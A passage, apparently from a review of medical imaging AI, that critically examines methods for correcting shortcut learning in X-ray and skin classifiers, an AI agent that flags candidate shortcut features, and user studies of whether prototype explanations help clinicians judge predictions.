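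If the dataset contains a few images that break the link, the developer can give them more weight instead of collecting new ones. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested this on chest X-rays. They chose training images so that sex predicted whether a patient had pleural effusion 95% of the time. One correction repeated the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis until all combinations were equally common. Another split the network's features into one set for the disease and one for sex, then penalised any statistical dependence between the two sets. The table gives AUCs.

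| Training | Original test set | Sex and disease unrelated | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Rebalanced | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Dependence penalty | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The uncorrected network's shortcut showed up only on a test set where the link between sex and disease was reversed. The network's AUC was the same on the original test set and on one with no such link.

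Müller and Berens conclude that combining the two corrections works best. On these X-rays, though, rebalancing alone produced nearly all of the improvement, and the extra 0.01 from combining them is well within the variation between training runs. The combination had a clearer advantage on eye scans with an artificial noise pattern, where it raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.98 when the link was reversed.

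Nadir and colleagues' results also support trying rebalancing first. They trained classifiers to detect pneumothorax in X-rays where medical devices were a shortcut, and measured accuracy separately for each combination of diagnosis and device. Weighting the groups equally raised the accuracy of the worst group from 35.6% to 71.0%. Their full method also trains the network to give similar features to images that differ only in the shortcut, preferably from the same patient. This added only 2 percentage points.

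Rebalancing can also reduce average accuracy. On skin photographs with rulers, an uncorrected classifier was 98.2% accurate on average but got every image in its worst group wrong. Weighting raised accuracy in the worst group to 58.6% but cut the average to 74.8%. Rebalancing also cannot work if every diseased patient has the shortcut and no healthy patient does, because the data contain no exceptions to emphasize.

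### Repeating the cycle

In a 2023 study, Pahde and colleagues repeated the cycle on three real shortcuts in skin photographs, using RRR on a VGG16. They kept each earlier penalty in place so the network wouldn't relearn that shortcut while they corrected the next one. They tested each network by pasting the shortcut into other images.

| Corrected so far | Accuracy with skin marker | With band-aid | With ruler | Ordinary images |
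|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.8% | 71.5% | 68.7% | 80.1% |
| Skin marker | 72.2% | 72.6% | 68.4% | 80.0% |
| Also band-aid | 72.3% | 74.6% | 68.6% | 79.7% |
| Also ruler | 72.4% | 74.5% | 71.8% | 79.9% |

The improvements are small, about 3 points at most, compared with 48 points for RR-ClArC on the planted circle, which did far more damage to begin with. On images with real shortcuts, the share of relevance on band-aids and rulers dropped by about two-thirds, which suggests a larger improvement than the accuracy does. Perhaps the network never depended on these objects as much as the heatmaps implied. Pasted objects can also cover part of the lesion, so some of the remaining errors may be unrelated to the shortcut.

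A developer has to generate the suspicious examples again after every revision because the old ones reflect the previous network. Correcting for skin markers alone reduced the relevance on band-aids from 45.5% to 35.0%, and correcting for rulers slightly raised the relevance on skin markers again. The cluster of band-aid images visible after the first round disappeared once the researchers corrected for band-aids. A new map might show a different shortcut that was previously too weak to notice.

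The network may also keep using the same shortcut in a form the old detector misses. In Pahde and colleagues' 2025 experiments with a vision transformer, RR-ClArC reduced the measured sensitivity to the circle from 1.47 to 0.00. But accuracy on images with the circle rose only from 27% to 31%, so a developer who checked only the sensitivity would have wrongly concluded that the repair was complete.

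Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, observed how this can happen in a bird classifier that used the background as a shortcut. When they penalised one fixed direction, training moved the information about the background to another direction. Recalculating the direction every 50 training steps raised accuracy in the worst group from about 85% to 95%. The transformer's failure may have the same cause, although Pahde and colleagues didn't test this.

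### Keeping a final test set

Each round also makes the test data a less reliable measure of accuracy, because the developer uses the results to decide what to change next. Suppose a developer tests 20 revisions of a network on 100 images each, and every revision has a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors are independent, the best one will score about 87% on average by luck alone. The developer would choose that network and overstate its accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

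Pahde and colleagues chose the strength of their penalties on one set of images and reported results on another, which is enough for a single round. A developer who repeats the cycle needs a further set of patients whose images were not used to find shortcuts, train detectors or choose between revisions. The shortcut should appear in this set both with and without the disease. Some images should contain it in its natural form, such as real photographs with black borders, because a network could stop responding to one pasted circle and still respond to others.

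### RoentMod: adding a disease to an X-ray

Most of these tests add or remove an object, but *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) adds a disease to a patient's chest X-ray. RoentMod combines an existing generator of artificial X-rays with a general image-editing program. It adds noise to the original X-ray, then removes the noise step by step, guided by a text request such as "right pleural effusion". Unlike an adversarial attack, it doesn't search for a change that fools a particular model.

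A radiologist and a radiology resident reviewed 800 edited images, 400 each, and judged 93% of them realistic. For the six diseases the researchers kept, the requested finding was present in 89 to 99% of images. The readers saw no genuine X-rays for comparison, so it isn't clear how many genuine ones they would have called unrealistic.

Cooke and colleagues then used RoentMod to add one disease at a time to normal X-rays and ran four published models on the edited images. A model should raise its prediction for the added disease and leave its predictions for unrelated diseases unchanged, but all four also raised predictions for other diseases. Ark+ was the least affected, yet after a lung mass was added, it ranked patients 20 to 58 percentile points higher for every other finding.

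Some of these increases may be correct. RoentMod also enlarged the heart in 35 to 50% of images for most other requested diseases, and in 92% when the requested disease was oedema (fluid in the lungs), so a model that predicted an enlarged heart in these images would often be right. This can't explain the rise for every disease, since the readers seldom saw an unrequested hernia, for example.

To correct the shortcut, the researchers trained a new model on 65,315 real X-rays from ChestX-ray14 and 136,000 artificial ones. They compared it with a published model trained only on real X-rays from the same collection. The results on PadChest, a collection of X-rays from a hospital in Spain, show how both models perform on new patients. The figures are AUCs.

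| Finding | ChestX-ray14: published / new | PadChest: published / new |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.89 / 0.91 |
| Oedema | 0.77 / 0.96 | 0.78 / 0.81 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.89 / 0.94 | 0.84 / 0.85 |
| Pneumonia | 0.74 / 0.80 | 0.67 / 0.69 |
| Hernia | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Mass | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.86 / 0.85 |

Apart from hernia, the gains were much smaller at the Spanish hospital. These gains may not all come from the edited images, because the two models' training also differed in other ways. Retraining the new model without the edited images would have been a better comparison.

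In the repeated stress test, the new model was much less affected by unrelated diseases, but it now tended to underpredict other diseases when one was present, because each edit had added only one requested disease. The retest also used RoentMod images, and the model may have learned to recognise traces of the editing program. Real X-rays from patients with two diseases would test both problems.

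### An AI agent that looks for shortcuts

An expert's time limits how often a developer can repeat the cycle. In another experiment by Fel and colleagues, an AI agent took over the expert's role in finding a shortcut. They trained a classifier on 1,152 chest X-rays from CheXpert, half with both a pneumothorax and a chest drain and half with neither. The drain therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly, and no training image showed which of the two the classifier should detect.

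A second network broke the X-rays' representation into 12,288 features, and the researchers kept the 120 that best separated patients with a pneumothorax from those without. Without access to drain labels, the agent, Claude Opus 5.5, described what each feature highlighted and scored from 0 to 10 how likely it was to be a shortcut. In one version the researchers asked it to look for tubes and drains, and in the other for anything that wasn't itself evidence of a pneumothorax. With the broader request, it also found ECG leads, printed text and the borders of images.

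The researchers used the high-scoring features to sort another set of X-rays into two groups, with more and fewer of the suspected cues. The difference between the groups' average activations gave a direction to penalise, and further directions captured variations such as the position of a drain. Without correction, the classifier was right on 33.3% of its worst group. Training on data balanced for drains raised this to 56.0%, and several penalties based on the agent's choices matched or exceeded that.

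The procedure still depended on drain labels. The researchers had used them to balance the 600 X-rays sorted using the agent's features, and to choose the settings that worked best for the worst-performing group. A developer who didn't suspect that drains were a shortcut couldn't have taken either step.

Each group had only 25 test patients, so 56% has a standard error of about 10 points, and the apparent advantage over balanced training could be luck. The test groups were also defined only by pneumothorax and drains, so they can't show whether the agent was right about the text, leads and borders, or whether penalising those features made the classifier safer.

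## Fetal ultrasound: whether prototypes help clinicians judge a prediction

In most of the cases so far, developers examined prototypes to find a model's faults before anyone used it. A clinician using the finished model must decide whether to believe its prediction for one patient. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested whether prototypes help with this decision. Their model estimates gestational age, or how far a pregnancy has progressed, from an ultrasound image of the fetus's head.

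### Three rounds of estimates

Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar (a doctor training as a specialist) estimated the age of the fetus in 65 ultrasound images, with ages spread fairly evenly between 13 and 42 weeks. In the first round they had only the images. In the second, at least a day later, they also saw the model's prediction. In the third, after at least one more day, they saw the prediction with prototypes.

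The model is a version of ProtoPNet, which bases its predictions on similarities to parts of training images. ProtoPNet chooses between categories, so the researchers divided the 29 weeks into 13 ranges, most about two weeks long. They also removed the smaller weights, so that four prototypes accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average, compared with 42% before. Readers saw heatmaps and boxes marking which part of the new image resembled which part of a training image.

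| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's predictions clearly helped clinicians. Adding prototypes reduced their error by a further 1.4 days, but this was not statistically significant. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the typical clinician would have done better by copying its predictions.

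Sonographers normally estimate gestational age by measuring the head and other structures and comparing the results with a growth chart. They aren't trained to do it by eye, and Nicolson and colleagues say that no experts in this task exist. This makes it hard to test whether prototypes help people catch a model's mistakes, because the readers were seldom more accurate than the model.

### Who improved and who got worse

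With prototypes, the average error fell for six readers, by 0.2 to 7.1 days, and rose for four, by 0.4 to 4.6 days. The smaller changes may be due to chance. If the change in a reader's error typically varies by 15 days from image to image, its average over 65 images will vary by about 2 days by chance. On that assumption, only about three readers clearly improved and two clearly got worse.

One reader who improved agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing prototypes and 98% afterwards, and this reader's error fell by 7.1 days. The prototypes made another reader lose interest in the model's opinion and stop looking at its predictions. This reader's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. The model was much more accurate than the readers, so prototypes could reduce a reader's error simply by persuading them to follow it, or increase it by discouraging them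 from doing so. This can't fully explain the results, because a third reader's error also fell by 7.1 days although their agreement rose only from 29% to 37%.

Some readers found the prototypes confusing. One couldn't understand why they sometimes came from pregnancies at a completely different stage. The model's design may be partly responsible. In the original ProtoPNet, each prototype belongs to one class, but in this model a prototype can count towards several age ranges, because fetuses of different ages share useful features. This is reasonable for estimating age, but hard to explain to a reader who has been told that "this looks like that".

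Readers who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to be those who had improved (the correlation with the change in error was −0.74). Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI didn't predict who would benefit, so a hospital couldn't have used these traits to decide who should see prototypes. But with ten readers, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderately useful predictor.

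### Measuring appropriate reliance

A good explanation should make clinicians follow a model when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. Gestational age is a number, so there is no obvious point at which a prediction becomes wrong. Nicolson and colleagues therefore compare the model with the reader. Let y be the true age, m the model's estimate, p₁ the reader's estimate alone and p₂ the reader's estimate after seeing the model's. They ask two questions:

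- Did the reader rely on the model? Yes, if |p₂ − m| < |p₁ − m|.
- Was the model better than the reader alone? Yes, if |m − y| < |p₁ − y|.

*Appropriate reliance* means that the two answers match. Relying on a model that wasn't better is over-reliance, and failing to rely on one that was better is under-reliance. Suppose the true age is 210 days, or 30 weeks:

| Reader alone | Model | Reader with model | Relied on it? | Model better? | Result |
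|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 205 | 200 | Yes | Yes | Appropriate |
| 190 | 205 | 185 | No | Yes | Under-reliance |
| 205 | 190 | 195 | Yes | No | Over-reliance |
| 205 | 190 | 205 | No | No | Appropriate |
| 200 | 222 | 211 | Yes | No | Over-reliance |

In the last row, the reader's error falls from 10 days to 1, yet this counts as over-reliance because the model's error was 12 days. Nicolson and colleagues designed the measure to assess whether relying on the model was justified, not whether the estimate improved. It also doesn't account for how far the reader's estimate moved. They measure that separately with the *weight of advice*, (p₁ − p₂) / (p₁ − m), which is 10/15 or 0.67 in the first row. The readers' average was 0.65 with predictions and 0.71 with prototypes, which again was not a significant difference.

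Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2% of images, which could also be chance. Even a statistically significant rise would have been hard to interpret, because a reader can score well without judging the predictions. If the model was better than the reader on 80% of the images, a reader who always moved towards its prediction would score 80%.

Over-reliance is closer to what a hospital wants to know. The study's average ratios imply that readers relied too much on the model for roughly 12 to 15% of images when they saw predictions alone, and 11 to 12% when they also saw prototypes. If prototypes helped readers reject bad predictions, the effect was small. A more direct test would count how often readers rejected the model's prediction, using only images on which the model was worse than the reader.

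The readers' confidence rose by only 0.06 on a five-point scale when they saw prototypes, though the increase was statistically significant. The test presumably treated hundreds of ratings from ten readers as independent observations, which would overstate the certainty of such a small difference. Readers who found the prototypes helpful gave more 2s and 4s and fewer 3s, and Nicolson and colleagues suggest that they were using the prototypes to calibrate their confidence. That would be useful if the estimates rated 2 were less accurate than those rated 4, but we can't tell this from the spread of ratings.

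The readers' agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1 out of 5, an increase that fell just short of statistical significance. By the end of the study, they were also less comfortable about using such a model in their own practice (3.5, down from 4.3), although the model had made them much more accurate.

### What ten readers can establish

Nicolson and colleagues compared the average errors as if different people had taken part in each round. Comparing each reader's own errors between rounds uses the data better, and gives an average improvement of 1.4 days from prototypes, with a 95% confidence interval from an improvement of 4.5 days to a deterioration of 1.7. Prototypes might therefore have helped more than half as much as the predictions did, or they might have done slight harm. With readers this variable, a study of ten has an 80% chance of detecting an average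 change of about 4.3 days. The same chance of detecting a change of 1.4 days would require about 80 readers.

Everyone also saw the prototypes last, so some of the extra accuracy and confidence could come from doing the task for the third time. A control group that repeated the second round would have shown how much.

Ten readers are enough to establish that the predictions helped this group, because the effect was large and agreement with the model doubled. Their responses also show that people can react to the same prototypes in opposite ways. The results can't establish that prototypes have no effect on average, or how radiologists would respond in a task they had trained for. All the reactions were first impressions, which might change with months of use.

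### Prototypes for wrong predictions

*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024) tested wrong predictions more directly. Six radiologists rated the malignancy of 36 lung nodules with help from Proto-Caps, the model with named features described in the skin cancer and fracture case. The researchers chose the nodules so that half of the model's predictions were wrong. For 12 nodules the radiologists saw only the prediction, for another 12 they also saw scores for features such as roundness, and for the other 12 they saw the prediction, the scores and a prototype for each feature.

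Prototypes gave the radiologists their highest accuracy when the model was right and their lowest when it was wrong. When it was wrong, their confidence in the model also tended to rise as they were given more explanation. Feature scores alone did not cause this harm.

This result is worrying, but it depends on very few images. Each type of explanation came with a different set of nodules, and only six in each set had wrong predictions, so the six shown with prototypes may have been harder. The radiologists also saw a single slice instead of the full scan they were used to, which may have made them easier to sway. The model is normally right much more than half the time, so in practice the benefit would occur far more often than the harm, but the harm falls on the patients for whom a second opinion matters most.

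### What the 2026 review counts as an example

A systematic review appears to contradict these results. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) examined 51 studies in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* and concluded that example-based methods gave the most consistently positive results. Eleven studies used such methods but showed clinicians quite different things.

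| Kind of example | What the person sees | Main evidence in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual example | The patient's own image, altered until the prediction flips | 118 people understood and trusted these more than heatmaps |
| Similar case | Individual past patients who resemble this one | Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% in a study of 16 clinicians |
| Group prototype | A typical image, or part of one | Gallée and colleagues' mixed result with six radiologists |

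The review's list also includes two studies of influence functions, a second study of a ProtoPNet-type model, and one that combines prototypes with medical concepts. The review doesn't include the paper by Nicolson and colleagues, which was published three days before the search ended.

Ud Din and colleagues call the study of 118 people their strongest evidence, but acknowledge that its participants were not medical experts. The study measured understanding, trust and satisfaction, none of which shows whether someone can spot a wrong prediction. The review lists Gallée and colleagues' study among the example-based methods, but puts its finding of increased confidence in wrong predictions in the section on heatmaps and other feature-based methods. Moving that finding to the example-based section would make the results there look less consistent.

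The case for prototypes therefore can't be based on the review's overall conclusion. Similar cases and counterfactual examples might help clinicians more, because both start from the patient in question, while a prototype may resemble that patient only loosely. But there is also little evidence for them. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), only two radiologists judged the 240 predictions. Compared with heatmaps, counterfactual examples had the desired effect of raising their confidence in correct positive predictions without significantly affecting their confidence in false ones.

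Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI*, introduced 16 therapists to a model that assesses the movements of stroke patients. In one condition, the therapists could explore similar training cases and see how well the model had done on them. Half of the model's outputs were wrong. Lee and colleagues report better reliance on the model, but correct rejections of wrong outputs rose only from 44.4% to 45.1% of all decisions. Each therapist made eight decisions in each condition, so the difference is about one decision in total.

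### What clinicians say they value

Clinicians' preferences don't show whether prototypes help either. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) asked 39 nurses and physicians about a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. They compared feature scores, counterfactual examples and if-then rules, but not prototypes or similar cases. On a scale from −2 to +2, clinicians' agreement that an explanation had increased their trust averaged 0.54 for feature scores, 0.37 for counterfactual examples and 0.30 for rules. Feature scores also led to the most changes in how clinicians ranked the signs that a patient was in danger. Almost half wanted to see several types of explanation together.

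This ranking is the reverse of the one in the study of 118 people, who preferred counterfactual examples. But those people had no medical training and were looking at images, whereas Brown and colleagues used tables of measurements, where a feature score may be easier to read. All five of their patients were also realistic high-risk cases that the model had correctly flagged. The clinicians had no false alarms to reject, so the study can't show which type of explanation best helps them spot one.

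Clinicians may want an explanation without using it to catch an error. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) found that 88% of 33 physicians thought it important for AI to explain a diagnosis, but half of them trusted false diagnoses across the survey's text and image explanations. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

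### Judging one patient or auditing a model

All these studies concern people making or judging individual predictions. Nicolson and colleagues state that they are studying this use, not debugging. An expert auditing a model looks for faults that affect many patients and has time to test a suspicious prototype, as in the skin cancer and fracture case. The sonographers spent less than 20 seconds per image on average and had no way to check whether a prototype was misleading them.

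Their results are therefore not evidence against such audits, but a prototype that helps an auditor find a plaster cast may not help a doctor examining a patient. Regulators also need to distinguish between these two uses. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can interpret its output correctly. Nicolson and colleagues argue that this requirement assumes explanations will help, and suggest that regulators also test how explanations affect the people who will use them.

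Some of the sonographers' complaints would be useful to an auditor. One said that the boxes sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the front, although the head in the new image was in a different position, and that some boxes covered areas too obscured by artefacts to analyse by eye. While this can only confuse a sonographer, an auditor could mask the obscured areas in many images and check whether the model's estimates change. If they do, the model may be relying on detail people can't see or using the artefacts as a shortcut. Testing it on images from another scanner would help to tell which.
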